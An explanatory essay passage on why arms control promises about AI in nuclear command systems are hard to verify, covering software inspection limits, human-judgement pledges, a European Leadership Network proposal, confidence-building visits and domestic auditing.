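Inspectors can verify many arms control treaties by counting missile silos or measuring nuclear material, but they cannot check software that way. If the United States let Russian inspectors examine every computer on an E-4C, the crew could still load a different AI model after the inspection. The inspection would also show Russia where to attack the aircraft's networks, so the Air Force would not agree to it.

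A promise about human decisions is even harder to verify than a promise to keep AI off an aircraft, because the same equipment can operate with or without real human judgement. A Russian observer who saw an American officer approve a warning could not tell whether she had examined the evidence or trusted the model. Former Soviet officials still disagreed about how automatic Perimeter was years after it entered service, so foreign inspectors would have little chance of determining this for another country's system.

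The European Leadership Network, a London-based security policy organisation, has proposed a more modest approach, which would halt the riskiest AI models until governments agree on how to assess them. For less risky models, officials would discuss keeping human control, while outside experts worked on practical ways to ensure oversight. These talks could produce common definitions and reveal misunderstandings, but they would not prove that the participants had told the truth.

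Governments could also exchange lists of tasks they do not give to AI, and report serious software failures to each other. They could invite foreign officers to an exercise with invented data and show them how staff check a machine's warning. The visitors would see only rehearsed procedures, which staff might not follow in a real crisis. Such visits could still reduce fear if foreign governments would otherwise have to guess at those procedures from the title of a contract.

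Nuclear-armed states may honor a promise to keep AI out of launch decisions even without inspections, because they have their own reasons not to leave those decisions to unreliable software. They have much less reason to limit the use of AI for advice, since faster summaries and plans could give them an advantage. Promises that cover advice therefore most need checking, but they are also the vaguest.

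Compliance is easier to check within a country. In the United States, Congress's auditor could do it, but only if the rule is precise enough to test. The auditor would struggle to decide whether the Air Force had kept a human in the loop for every "critical" action, but could easily find out whether an AI agent had ever sent a message that no officer had approved.
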